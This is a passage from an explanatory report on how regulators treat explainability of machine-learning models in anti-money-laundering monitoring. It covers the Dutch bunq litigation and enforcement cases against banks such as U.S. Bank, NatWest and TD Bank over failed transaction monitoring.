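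This matters more to a supervisor than to an investigator, because an investigator can test the explanation against the account, while a supervisor often receives it from a bank seeking approval. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend requiring several methods for complex models. That is sensible if the bank must show all the results, but less so if it can pick the one that looks best.

Even a perfect attribution shows only how the model reached a score, not whether the customer is laundering money. In the earlier example, a model trained on defensive reports scored cash-heavy shops above trading companies that were riskier. An accurate explanation would attribute the shops' high scores to cash, and an analyst who already believed that cash was suspicious would probably find it convincing. A validator could use the same explanation to ask whether anyone had ever checked that belief. Explanations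 are therefore good for finding questionable patterns in a model, such as heavy reliance on nationality, but they help little with launderers the model misses, because nobody asks for the reasons behind a low score.

### What the authorities asked for

In November 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in financial firms' use of AI, known as FEAT. They are voluntary and mostly concern the people a firm makes decisions about. On request, the firm should clearly explain to these people what data it used and how the data affected the decision. It should also give them ways to ask questions, appeal and request a review. The authority recognised that too much transparency could help people manipulate a model, which is a particular concern when the person asking may be a money launderer.

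The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank, issued its own principles for using AI in a July 2019 discussion paper, grouped under soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency. Under these principles, firms should be able to explain how they used AI and, where reasonably appropriate, how the applications worked. This wording left room for complex models, which the central bank plainly expected firms to use.

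In a July 2021 report on new technology, the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering, described the difficulty of explaining advanced tools as one obstacle to adopting them. It also urged governments to keep their rules flexible, technology-neutral and focused on outcomes. Explainability and a focus on outcomes can conflict, because a rule about outcomes would let a bank use whatever works best, while a demand for explanations favours simple methods. Nobody in this field can measure outcomes well enough to resolve the conflict.

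The banks' position, set out in the Wolfsberg Group's principles of December 2022, was fairly close to the authorities'. The group wanted banks to understand the limits of the technology they relied on, remain accountable for it, and apply controls in proportion to the risk. It supported openness about the use of AI, except where this would help criminals evade detection or breach the confidentiality of reports. Banks have an obvious interest in that exception, but it is hard to object to, since the law already imposes much of it. The exception doesn't justify withholding an explanation from a supervisor, who can see material that a customer can't.

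None of these texts specified how accurate an explanation had to be or how anyone should test it, so banks had to guess what an examiner would accept. In August 2025, the Bank for International Settlements started Project Noor with Hong Kong's monetary authority and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority to build prototype tools that explain a model's logic in terms people can follow, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Innovation Hub launches Project Noor to explain AI models* (2025).

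### Should the rules bend for better models?

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that existing guidance requires the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain. Banks have to rate a model as riskier if it is complex, and riskier models face stricter requirements.

Models are harder to explain when firms buy them from outside suppliers. In a 2024 UK survey, half the firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because they relied on such suppliers. The United Arab Emirates tells banks to treat a supplier's model as unfit for purpose if they do not fully understand it, while Japan accepts validation based on the best information available. The UAE's approach would exclude a lot of monitoring software, including some that might work well, but Japan's makes it easy for a bank to defer to a supplier that won't explain its model.

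As a first step, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest requiring developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one by showing how much better it performs under a range of conditions. This is a modest requirement, but it is useful because the complex model may not perform better. They cite a Canadian report that disputes the assumption that accuracy and interpretability always conflict.

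Their more ambitious proposal is a waiver that would let a firm use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler models. In return, the firm would need safeguards such as frequent tests of the model's stability, human oversight, and circuit breakers that automatically stop the model in extreme situations. For uses with a large potential impact, the firm should be ready to drop the model quickly if it finds serious flaws.

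The proposal makes good sense for credit, where a lender can eventually compare predictions with defaults. It is much harder to apply to money laundering, where trials mostly measure how well a model predicts the bank's own reports. A strict supervisor would never grant the waiver on that evidence, while a lenient one would grant it because the model matched the bank's past reporting. The safeguards would still be worth having. For example, a bank that keeps its old rules ready can switch off a faulty model without leaving its customers unmonitored.

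Financial authorities have not agreed to such waivers, and a new version has since replaced the American guidance the paper covers. The paper also warns that a language model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

### What EU law adds

Two EU laws deal with the subject more concretely than the principles. Article 76 of the anti-money-laundering regulation, which also gives customers the right to an explanation mentioned earlier, permits banks to make decisions through automated processes, including AI. But the system may use only data that the bank has obtained through its customer checks. Decisions to accept, refuse or drop a customer, or to change how closely the bank examines one, require meaningful human intervention.

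How much protection this gives depends on how "meaningful" is interpreted. An analyst who approved 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to read a file. The list of decisions also omits closing an alert, so a bank could probably let a model close low-scoring alerts by itself, provided this did not change how closely the bank checked the customer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that general data protection law gives people a broader right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them.

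The EU AI Act takes a light approach to systems that detect financial crime. It classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on data, documentation and human oversight, but it makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. Its list of high-risk uses does not include banks' monitoring for money laundering. It also exempts financial intelligence units from the high-risk category for law enforcement systems when they carry out administrative analysis under anti-money-laundering law. A bank's loan model may therefore face stricter technical rules than the model it uses to decide which customers to report to the authorities.

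The Act bans systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from a profile of their traits. A monitoring system that scores transactions should fall outside the ban, particularly if a person then investigates. A customer risk score based only on traits like nationality and age could come close to the ban, although banks will rarely have reason to leave transactions out of the score.

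### bunq's standard customer

The best-known court case on how far a supervisor may dictate a bank's methods came from the Netherlands. It involved bunq, an app-based bank in Amsterdam that has held a licence since 2014. The Dutch central bank examined bunq in November 2018 and found several breaches of the anti-money-laundering rules. On 18 July 2019 it issued a formal instruction ordering bunq to end them.

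The most disputed part of the case concerned a bank's duty to establish the purpose and intended nature of its relationship with a customer, roughly what the customer wants the account for. Banks usually ask the customer. bunq instead assigned each new customer a regular user profile derived from data analysis and AI. According to Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, the profile included an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. The vast majority of customers fitted it. If someone made 600 payments in a month, bunq could see that the account was not serving its expected purpose.

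The central bank argued that giving every customer the same profile did not amount to investigating why a particular customer wanted an account. It wanted bunq to ask every new customer explicitly, according to the Dutch trade magazine Computable. Both methods have merit. A launderer can claim that the account is for wages and groceries. But the bank can compare a recorded answer with later behaviour, and it can't tell from a standard profile that someone with modest, regular payments is using the account for another person.

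bunq objected to the instruction and, when that failed, went to court, which Dutch banks seldom do against their supervisor. In February 2021 the Rotterdam court annulled one part of the decision, on how the central bank would check that bunq had complied. Both sides appealed, and on 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, gave its judgment.

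The tribunal held that the law requires a bank to establish the purpose of its relationship with a customer but does not prescribe how. bunq could therefore establish the purpose through its profiles and use it as a basis for monitoring customers' transactions. The central bank had to prove a breach, and showing that bunq had not used the customary method was not enough.

bunq did not win on everything. The tribunal upheld the finding that it had not properly investigated the source of customers' money. It also upheld the finding on politically exposed persons, people who hold prominent public positions and so carry a higher risk of corruption, because bunq lacked adequate procedures for identifying and accepting them. Allen & Overy count these two. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds a third, a failure to establish who ultimately owned some customers, and the central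 bank's later account of the judgment cites the provision on ownership as well. On the other points, it acknowledged, the tribunal had found its evidence insufficient.

### Had the central bank banned AI?

On the day of the judgment, bunq (2022) presented the case as a dispute with an antiquated regulator over the use of modern technology. The press largely adopted this account. Dutch News' *Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering, court rules* (2022) did so in its headline, and a year later Dutch News' *Court slashes Bunq fine over money laundering checks* (2023) still said that the central bank had been wrong to ban bunq from screening clients with AI.

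According to Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring allowed*, the central bank thought that bunq's use of new technologies did not produce adequate customer checks. This account is more accurate than one that presents the dispute as opposition to AI itself. The instruction ordered bunq to end breaches of particular legal duties, none of which concerned AI as such. In the same month, the central bank published its principles for firms that used AI, which suggests that it did not oppose the technology.

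Still, bunq had a real grievance. The central bank had refused to accept its method as sufficient for one duty, and a bank that has to ask every customer anyway gains little from a model meant to replace the question. For a bank built around automation, the refusal could feel much like a ban.

The case is also less relevant to explainability than its fame suggests. Anyone can understand a profile with limits on age, payments and balance, even if choosing those limits took a lot of data analysis. The dispute was over whether a bank could infer information from data instead of asking the customer, and the tribunal did not have to decide whether a bank may rely on a model that nobody can explain.

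The judgment established only that bunq's approach could be lawful, and did not measure how well it worked. bunq (2022) told its users that the ruling would lead to progress that made banking safer for everyone. It may have, but the judgment contains no count of launderers caught or missed.

### A change of tone before the judgment

The Dutch central bank (DNB) made its best-known change of tone a month before the ruling, so the ruling can't have caused it. In September 2022, DNB published *Van herstel naar balans* ("From recovery to balance"). It wanted banks to put more effort into checking high risks and less into checking low ones.

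According to the Dutch Ministry of Finance, the central bank wanted to give banks more room to use machine learning for customer risk scores and transaction monitoring, and to combine data so that they could detect unusual transactions more easily. Banks would have to safeguard privacy and transparency and guard against discrimination. The central bank also wanted to talk to legislators about removing legal obstacles to useful methods.

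Some lawyers were unimpressed, because the law had been risk-based for years. VBK's *Trendbreuk in toezicht DNB bij bestrijding financieel-economische criminaliteit* (2022) argued that the central bank did not seem to intend any change of policy. This was formally correct, but a report that changed no rules could still encourage hesitant banks if examiners acted on it.

The minister, answering questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, declined to comment on an individual case and said it was primarily up to the central bank to assess what the ruling meant for its supervision.

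The ruling also left open the more difficult question of how a bank could show that a model was good enough. The Dutch Banking Association addresses it in its white paper with the test of net improvement described earlier. A supervisor can argue with a bank about such a test without prescribing the bank's method.

### Four files and an outlier model

Meanwhile, in December 2022, the central bank lowered two older fines it had imposed on bunq in August 2020. The Rotterdam court lowered them further in August 2023. Dutch News put the reduction at 85%. Three weeks after the ruling, the two sides agreed by telephone not to appeal. bunq later said the central bank had also promised not to act on anything that happened before that call, which the central bank denied.

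DNB had examined bunq again in 2022, after deciding the year before to give it a last chance. DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan bunq B.V* (2025) describes how the regulator chose the files. It first asked for 26, all for customers bunq had classed as high-risk. To pick the 15 private customers, it ran an isolation forest, the anomaly-detection method described earlier, on transaction data without names, and its supervisors made the final selection from the results. They chose the 11 business customers by hand, because these differed too much from each other for the model to work well. Ten more files followed, four of which bunq selected.

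The regulator, which had a reputation for banning AI, was thus using machine learning to choose which customer files to examine. It didn't need to explain why the model flagged a customer as unusual, because the case would rest on what people found in the file. The same reasoning applies to a bank's alerts. An opaque score does relatively little harm if it only starts an investigation that produces its own reasons, but is much more troubling if it alone closes a case or an account.

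In May 2025 the central bank fined bunq €2.6 million over four of these files, for the period from January 2021 to May 2022. For one customer, a flower trader, bunq had expected €20,000 to €40,000 a month to pass through the account. Within months of opening it, the customer was predicting about €1.5 million a month, more than 37 times the upper figure. The customer said it bought flowers from Kenya, Ecuador, Colombia and Israel, but no payments to those countries appeared in the account. Large sums arrived from Russia and Belarus, and a good deal went to the Czech Republic and Lithuania.

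bunq's monitoring system raised many alerts, so it did not overlook the customer. An analyst asked the company for an explanation and received some documents, then called the turnover a "very high amount but their connections with suppliers justify it". A colleague approved, and bunq asked nothing further about the answers.

In all four files, the central bank found that staff had often closed alerts without giving a reason, or with a reason that nobody could follow. When they did investigate, they looked almost exclusively at the single transaction and not at the customer as a whole. According to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025), bunq also could not show why it had reported some transactions but not others with similar characteristics. Although the automated system had missed some striking transactions, and the files bunq first supplied lacked the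 rationale behind the alerts, most of the missing explanations were for decisions made by people.

bunq had several objections, which DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025) sets out. It called the files unrepresentative and accused the central bank of hunting for faults. It argued that poor record-keeping was not in itself a breach of the duty to monitor, that no monitoring system is watertight, and that a bank is not a detective agency.

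The point about selection is partly right. Files chosen because they look unusual can't show how often bunq failed across all its customers, but they can prove that it failed in those files, and high-risk customers are the ones a bank is supposed to watch most closely. The argument about records is less convincing. An analyst may have had good reasons for closing an alert, but if nobody wrote them down, neither the bank's validators nor the supervisor can tell whether the decision was careful or careless.

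The central bank rejected the objection in October 2025, and bunq appealed to the courts the following month. By then, bunq had completed a repair programme, which the central bank counted in its favour. Traditional banks have had similar problems. *ABN Amro fined €8.5 million for inadequate money laundering checks* (NL Times, July 2026) reported a penalty for structural shortcomings in how one of the largest Dutch banks monitored some of its high-risk customers. The fine was more than three times bunq's, which makes it less likely that the later action against bunq was a continuation of the dispute about technology.

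### Customers who asked why

bunq's customers also went looking for explanations, and some took their cases to Kifid, the Dutch complaints body for financial services. In Kifid's *Uitspraak 2025-0043* (2025), bunq had ended a customer's contract immediately because of unusual activity. The customer wanted to know why. bunq answered that its duty of secrecy under the anti-money-laundering law prevented it from saying more. The committee rejected this argument in a non-binding ruling and held that bunq had not validly ended the contract.

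Twelve days later, Kifid (2025) found in a binding decision that bunq had given too little justification for closing another customer's account, and ordered the bank to reopen it.

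## Enforcement cases over failed monitoring systems, 2018 to 2026

The Dutch central bank fined bunq €2.6 million over four customer files. In 2024 TD Bank, the US arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, paid roughly a thousand times as much after most of its transactions bypassed its monitoring system for years. The official orders behind the large penalties quote internal memos and test results that no bank would have published voluntarily, so they are the best public evidence of how monitoring fails. But authorities bring few such cases and tend to pick the worst, so the orders can't show how often monitoring fails.

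### Alert caps at U.S. Bank

From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts its transaction monitoring system could raise each month, according to an order FinCEN issued in February 2018. The bank ran 22 automated queries on customers' transactions and capped the six that raised the most alerts. A customer could match a query and still go unexamined because the quota was full. The bank also blocked new alerts on an account for 90 days after the last one, however suspicious the later activity looked. In 2013, a limited review of three queries found that this block had suppressed about 6,900 alerts worth investigating.

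The caps let the bank employ fewer investigators. In 2012 it had more than $340 billion in assets but only 30 AML investigators, and an employee complained in notes that the number of alerts staff reviewed increasingly depended "solely on staffing levels".

The bank knew the caps were causing it to miss suspicious activity because it ran below-threshold tests on cases just under the limits. In November 2011 its staff concluded that half the transactions they had reviewed this way over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. In the 2017 survey of large US banks, one ordinary alert in 25 led to such a report. Some of U.S. Bank's reports may have been defensive, but an outside consultant later reached a similar result. The consultant reviewed 68 accounts that had fallen below the limits in 2013 and could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of them, or 38%.

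The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 instead of raising the caps. Its AML officer had warned the chief compliance officer in 2009 that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the tests should lead to more work on alerts. FinCEN concluded that the bank ended the tests because they kept revealing a problem it was not fixing.

The bank also failed to validate the software properly. The OCC found in 2008 that the bank had not validated it, and in 2010 that the person who had since validated it was not independent. After that, the manager of the software wrote the validation himself and asked a colleague to confirm that it made sense. The manager told the colleague "you are sufficient" for now, but admitted that a regulator might one day insist on outside auditors, which would cost at least "tens of thousands".

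Compliance staff also hid the caps from the OCC. The chief compliance officer deleted references to the caps from a presentation that employees had prepared for the chief executive.

The bank later re-examined six-month samples of past transactions, which produced more than 24,000 new alerts and 2,121 late reports on over $700 million of suspicious activity. The penalties came to about $600 million, most of which the parent company forfeited to the Justice Department. In 2020 FinCEN also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, who had overseen compliance, $450,000 for his part in the failures.

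All monitoring systems leave some activity below the alert threshold. U.S. Bank's offence was to limit alerts according to how many staff it had, and to keep that limit after it failed the bank's own test. FinCEN had already told the industry that it considered such caps reckless.

### Data that the rules never saw

U.S. Bank also let non-customers send money through a large money transmitter at its branches, and it never fed those transfers into its monitoring system. The other cases involved similar gaps.

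Commonwealth Bank of Australia agreed in June 2018 to pay A$700 million to settle a case brought by AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency and AML supervisor. The bank had installed machines that accepted large cash deposits and credited them at once. Over about three years, a coding error made the bank late in filing 53,506 reports of cash transactions of A$10,000 or more. Filing these reports was mechanical and required no judgment about suspicion, but no one noticed the failure. The bank also admitted that its monitoring had not worked as intended on 778,370 accounts.

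In 2021, NatWest pleaded guilty to three offences and became the first bank convicted under Britain's money laundering regulations. The sentencing remarks in *Regina (The Financial Conduct Authority) v National Westminster Bank Plc* (Cockerill, 2021) describe the bank's dealings with Fowler Oldfield, a gold dealer. When the company opened its account in 2011, NatWest expected it to turn over £15 million a year, none of it in cash. Over five years the company deposited about £365 million, including £264 million in cash, at times up to £1.8 million a day.

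NatWest's system treated cash paid in through the bank's cash centres as cheques. It therefore applied the weaker rules for cheques, where these existed, and the bank sometimes switched those off because they raised too many alerts. During a data clean-up in 2013, the company's recorded line of business changed from precious metals to wholesale metals and ores, and its customer risk score fell from high to low. The bank has never been able to say for certain how this happened. The Financial Conduct Authority's *2021 fines* (2021) lists the fine as £264.8 million.

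Coinbase Europe, the Irish subsidiary of the American cryptocurrency exchange, had 21 monitoring rules, five of which checked the parties to a transaction against lists of addresses linked to crimes such as ransomware. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025) explains that three configuration errors made these five rules miss some matches. As a result, the company did not properly monitor nearly a third of its transactions in the year to April 2022. These 30.4 million transactions were worth about €176 billion.

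When the group reran the five rules, it found 184,790 transactions that needed further review. The company eventually filed 2,708 reports, about one for every 11,000 transactions it had failed to monitor properly. The reports covered transactions worth €13 million, less than the fine of €21.5 million. The fine reflected a discount for settling and the company's revenue, which averaged €417 million a year according to Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025). A penalty calculated this way depends little on how much crime got through, and the central bank says it can't tell whether any of the reported transactions involved a criminal offence.

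Staff found the first of the three errors in August 2021, and a validation by an outside firm uncovered the other two in April 2022. Those two errors are a counterexample to the American Bankers Association's 2021 letter, in which the association said that none of the bankers it had asked could name a problem that model review had found.

Starling, a British app-based bank, had the same weakness in its sanctions screening, which compares customers' names with a government list of people and firms under financial sanctions. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), Starling discovered in January 2023 that its software had used only a fraction of the list since 2017. The bank had grown from about 43,000 customers to 3.6 million over that period. Starling had also agreed with the FCA in September 2021 to stop opening accounts for high-risk customers while it improved its controls. It set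 up no formal programme to check that it was keeping the agreement, and opened 54,359 accounts in breach of it. The new customers included 294 people whom Starling had previously removed over financial crime concerns. The FCA fined the bank £29 million.

### Rules that nobody updated

In December 2021 the FCA fined HSBC £63.9 million for weaknesses in its transaction monitoring from 2010 to 2018. The bank used automated systems in Britain to monitor hundreds of millions of transactions a month. Until 2014 it did not consider whether its scenarios, the patterns its system searched for, covered the relevant risks. It also failed to test and update the settings properly, or to check that the data were accurate and complete. A competent validator could have found all of these failures, and the FCA notes that HSBC had received numerous warnings.

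TD Bank is the most extreme case. It did not automatically monitor most check activity or any domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the US network for wages and bill payments. The US Department of Justice calculates that 92% of the bank's transaction volume went unmonitored from January 2018 to April 2024. That was about $18.3 trillion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*. Most of it was surely wages, rent and other ordinary payments. According to FinCEN, TD should have reported about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions, but nobody can know the full amount because so much went unmonitored.

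The Justice Department also found that TD added no scenarios from 2014 through 2022. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) mentions a dozen introduced between 2013 and 2015, so the two accounts differ slightly on when the bank stopped adding scenarios, but they agree on the years that followed. From 2017 to 2021, staff proposed six new scenarios for risks they had identified, and the bank introduced none.

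TD Bank twice suspended changes to its monitoring scenarios, the rules that flag suspicious transactions, while it waited for better software. It stopped all changes during an upgrade that began in late 2016. The bank expected to finish within a year, but the upgrade took until December 2019. By then it was already considering a different supplier, which it chose in early 2021, and it paused changes again. The new system started to come into use only in August 2024.

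In 2011 managers suspended a monitoring scenario that flagged large cash deposits in business accounts, supposedly for a short time, but it stayed off for at least a decade. The scenario would have raised more than 150 alerts on one group of customers who claimed to trade in precious metals.

Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, is an example of how TD monitored new products. TD launched it in 2017 and eventually monitored it with scenarios written for wire transfers, which flagged totals of at least $9,000 or $10,000 over five business days. But Zelle limited customers to $2,500 a day and $10,000 in 30 days, so a sender could reach those totals only by using most of the monthly limit in a single week. An AML manager observed at the time that Zelle payments got lost among much larger wires. The bank introduced a scenario specifically for Zelle in February 2023.

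### Thresholds tuned to raise fewer alerts

TD's managers worked under what they called a "flat cost paradigm", meaning that AML spending should not rise. Spending stayed roughly flat from 2017 to 2019 while the bank's assets grew. The budget influenced TD's thresholds in much the same way as the fixed monthly quota of alerts did at U.S. Bank, though TD had no such quota.

In 2018, TD's internal auditors found that the scenarios did not cover every country the bank considered high-risk. At a later meeting, managers approved only changes that would not increase the number of false positives. Staff could therefore remove countries that had become safer but not add those that had become riskier. Adding all the missing countries to the scenarios for cash withdrawals would have increased their monthly alerts by more than 250%.

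TD tested its thresholds, but for years it focused mainly on the share of alerts that led to reports and on reducing false positives. Validators criticised the method as statistically inadequate in 2015, and in 2017 they asked for an approach that considered "not only avoiding false positives but also capturing true positives". TD adopted a new method and later a process for reviewing scenarios, but by 2020 half the mandatory reviews had been outstanding for three years.

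A bank's statistics show false positives but not missed cases, so a bank that tunes its system using those statistics will usually raise its alert thresholds, even if nobody intends to miss crime. At TD, the pressure to save money was more deliberate. In their annual self-assessments, the global head of AML and the officer responsible for the US program both listed developing the program without increasing costs as an accomplishment.

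### Alerts and accounts in the queue

An alert is useful only if someone reviews it. In 2018 TD had more than 70,000 overdue alerts, and staff had processed fewer than 60% of alerts on time. When a senior executive expressed concern the following year, the global head of AML responded partly by looking for ways to "scale back review or investigative rigor".

As investigators worked through the queue of alerts, they asked TD to close more accounts. This created a second queue of closure requests, and until about mid-2019 a single employee reviewed those for personal accounts. From 2018 to 2021, customers whose accounts TD had decided to close, or was considering closing, received more than $5 billion.

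Bank staff noticed some of what the software missed. Branch employees reported members of a money laundering network run by Da Ying Sze, which put more than $400 million through the bank. An investigations manager told them to stop reporting these people for six months because an investigation was already under way. Some employees took such instructions to mean that the activity was acceptable. Relying on staff vigilance also had limits, because Sze had given bank employees at least $57,000 in gift cards.

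Coinbase Europe had two backlogs. The first was a pile of alerts caused by rapid growth, which the company disclosed to the Central Bank of Ireland when it applied for registration in 2022. The second came from the faulty rules. Coinbase Europe did not yet know about it, and its American sister company, which ran the monitoring, had not told it. The sister company had finished rerunning the rules by August 2022, but the review of the results started only in May 2023 and took until March 2025. The central bank regards the two kinds of backlog as very different risks. In the first, the system had at least identified the cases, while in the second nobody had looked at them for signs of high-risk activity.

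### Causes and cover-ups

The table sorts the seven cases by cause. "Yes" means the cause is prominent in the official findings or the firm's admissions. A dash doesn't prove the problem was absent.

| Firm | Main period | Missing or wrong data | Outdated rules | Limits set to save work | Tests or warnings ignored | Backlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank | 2009–2014 | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – |
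| Commonwealth Bank | 2012–2015 | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| NatWest | 2012–2016 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| HSBC | 2010–2018 | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| TD Bank | 2012–2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starling | 2017–2023 | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Coinbase Europe | 2021–2025 | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |

Missing or wrong data is the only cause common to all seven cases. It is also one of the easier causes to check for, since a bank can compare the number of transactions in its ledgers with the number that reached the monitoring system. This comparison would have exposed most of TD's gap within days, but it would not have caught NatWest's cash, which reached the system mislabelled.

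The next category, ignored tests and warnings, has six cases. At NatWest, the accounting firm KPMG pointed out in 2011 that high-risk customers received no special automated monitoring. The bank did not introduce rules for them until March 2016, three months before the offence period ended.

Regulators seldom seem to impose a large penalty for a technical fault alone. Coinbase corrected its configuration errors within weeks of finding them, but the central bank treated the delay in reporting them as an aggravating factor. When describing its monitoring of Zelle to one of its regulators, TD repeatedly cited the wire scenarios but did not describe the thresholds. The pattern continued in 2026, when US enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster, concentrated on willful misconduct and repeat offenders. In July New York fined Swedbank $50 million for withholding information from the regulator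 rather than for its AML controls. In August FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services, its second action against the firm and its largest against a broker-dealer under the Bank Secrecy Act.

To prove a willful violation in a US civil case, FinCEN need only show reckless disregard or willful blindness, not a bad motive. Even so, the orders against U.S. Bank and TD describe years of written warnings, which are much stronger grounds for a penalty than a missed case that looks obvious only in hindsight.

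TD's penalties were the largest by far. ABA Banking Journal (2024) lists a criminal penalty of $1.43 billion, a forfeiture of $452.4 million and a $1.3 billion penalty from FinCEN. Penalties of $450 million from the OCC and $123.5 million from the Federal Reserve counted towards those amounts. TD admitted the facts in its plea agreements and neither admitted nor denied the rest.

### Has anyone paid for an opaque model?

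No supervisor appears to have published a penalty imposed mainly because a machine learning model was opaque. The failures in the seven cases above involved readable rules, wrong codes, incomplete lists and too few staff.

The NatWest case comes closest to involving machine learning. Besides its specific rules, the bank had a system-wide rule called the "Security Blanket", which compared the activity in an account with past activity across all accounts. This was a statistical search for anomalies, nearer to machine learning than a fixed limit on cash deposits. Nobody reviewed or tuned it between 2008 and 2016, partly because the operation was so complex and partly because it needed a separate test environment. Cockerill lists this as one of several weaknesses. The complaint was that the bank had neglected the rule, and nobody accused it of being unable to explain an alert. But complexity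 had made the rule harder to maintain, as it can with a learned model.

The lack of a published penalty is weak evidence about what supervisors object to in private. US examiners' reports are confidential, and banks are not allowed to publish them. If an examiner told a bank to withdraw a model that the bank could not explain, and the bank complied, there would be no penalty or public record. Enforcement orders also summarise years of conduct under broad headings such as internal controls, which could hide a dispute about a model.

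Opacity was arguably not the main danger in these cases. Anyone at TD could have compared a $10,000 threshold with a $2,500 daily limit, and some employees did. They understood the problem but lacked the authority or budget to fix it, so making the rules easier to read would not have helped. The memos at U.S. Bank are even clearer evidence, because the managers understood exactly what the caps did.

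The other reading is that few banks relied on learned models in these years, so the cases provide little evidence about them. The dates support this reading, because banks began to use machine learning for monitoring around 2018, and most of the conduct at U.S. Bank, Commonwealth Bank, NatWest and HSBC was over by then. If one monitoring system in twenty had used a learned model, and such systems failed as often as the others, there would be about a 70% chance that none of the seven cases involved one. If one in five had used a learned model, the chance would still be about 21%, so seven cases are too few to show that learned models are safer.

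The two readings are compatible. The cases show that a system can fail disastrously even when everyone can read its rules, so a supervisor who asks only whether a bank can explain its model would miss most of what went wrong in them. Opacity could still be harmful, because it can make a failure harder to notice. If a feed labels cash as cheques and a cash rule produces no alerts, a validator can trace the problem to the wrong label. A learned score that uses hundreds of features might drop only a little for the affected customers, giving nobody an obvious reason to investigate.

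Some of the old systems were also opaque, though not because of machine learning. NatWest could not determine why its process had downgraded Fowler Oldfield. TD discovered that millions of accounts had no customer risk score, because of faulty links between records, and five months later its staff were still looking for the cause. In both cases, nobody had kept track of how several ordinary databases affected each other.

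### Toward new tools or away from them

Heavy penalties over old monitoring systems ought to make banks more willing to replace them. FinCEN's settlement with U.S. Bank gave the bank credit for large investments in staff and technology. HSBC was fined in 2021 over its old monitoring, and by 2023 it was the best-known user of Google's machine-learning product. The fine may have contributed, but large banks had been experimenting with machine learning for years, and HSBC might well have adopted the product anyway.

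After a scandal, a bank can usually satisfy the authorities fastest by hiring people. TD nearly doubled its AML staff in the six months to May 2024. New software takes years, and a bank may stop maintaining its old system in the meantime, as TD did. If TD had kept adding scenarios to the old system, the delay would have done much less damage.

U.S. Bank's case could also discourage banks from using machine learning to rank alerts, which is one of its main uses. When analysts have time to read only the highest-ranked alerts, the ranking can look a lot like an alert cap. OCBC's money-mule model, for example, scores far more cases each week than its analysts can investigate. A bank in this position should differ from U.S. Bank if it samples the alerts it leaves out, and adds staff or lowers the threshold when the sample turns up too much suspicious activity. A cautious compliance officer might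 still prefer not to argue this with an examiner.

Another fear is that a new monitoring system will produce evidence against the old one, as TD's did. In a 2023 test covering five and a half months, TD's replacement system picked up about $1 trillion in wire transfers that the old one did not monitor. One AML manager wrote "WOW". Executives saw at least four presentations comparing the two systems between August 2023 and February 2024, but they neither told regulators nor put temporary controls in place. FinCEN used the comparison against the bank.

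The US agencies said in their 2018 statement that they would not automatically treat an existing process as deficient because a pilot had found more suspicious activity. TD's treatment is consistent with that promise, since the bank had known about some of the gaps for years and then did not disclose the measurements. A bank that reports such a result promptly is in a far better position. But prompt reports that end without a penalty rarely become public, so other banks mostly see the cases in which a comparison led to one.

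Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. A researcher could compare how quickly penalised banks and similar unpenalised ones adopted machine learning, much as Gara and colleagues compared inspected and uninspected banks in Italy. Supervisors would have to release data on which banks use machine learning and for what, and so far they have published little beyond surveys.

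## US agencies withdraw model guidance and turn to results, 2025 to 2026

US authorities penalised TD Bank in 2024 for monitoring too little. Over the next two years they mostly addressed the opposite complaint, that supervisors made banks do a lot of compliance work that did not help the police. In April 2025 the Treasury Secretary promised to let banks give lower risks a lower priority. FinCEN's (2026) proposal for new program rules also quotes his criticism of supervisors for a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". Large penalties still continued. Bank of America received a $1.2 billion fine in October 2026, according to Meizlish's *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine* (2026).

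### Reviews and records that banks could drop

On 9 October 2025 FinCEN and the four federal banking agencies answered four questions in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025). They stressed that the answers changed no legal requirement. The answers were meant to show banks which of their practices the law had never required. In one, the agencies explained that a bank need not report a cash deposit merely because it is close to $10,000. The other three dealt with repeat reports and record-keeping.

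In October 2000 FinCEN suggested, as a rule of thumb, that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, this became an expectation that banks would review the customer again after every report. FinCEN now says that banks don't have to do a separate review, manual or automated. They can rely on their ordinary monitoring if it is reasonably designed to catch such activity.

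Suppose a bank notices suspicious activity at the car wash on day 0 and files a report on day 30. Under the old suggestion, the next 90-day period ends on day 120 and the second report is due on day 150. If the activity continues, the bank files again on days 240 and 330, making four reports on one customer in the first year. Some may contain something new, such as another recipient abroad, but others repeat what the police already have. If banks take up the offer, the number of reports could fall without any loss of information. Weaker detection would also reduce the published totals, so the totals alone won't show why they fell.

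FinCEN also said that banks do not have to document a decision not to file, although it had encouraged such documentation since at least 2006. For banks that still want a record, a short statement is usually enough.

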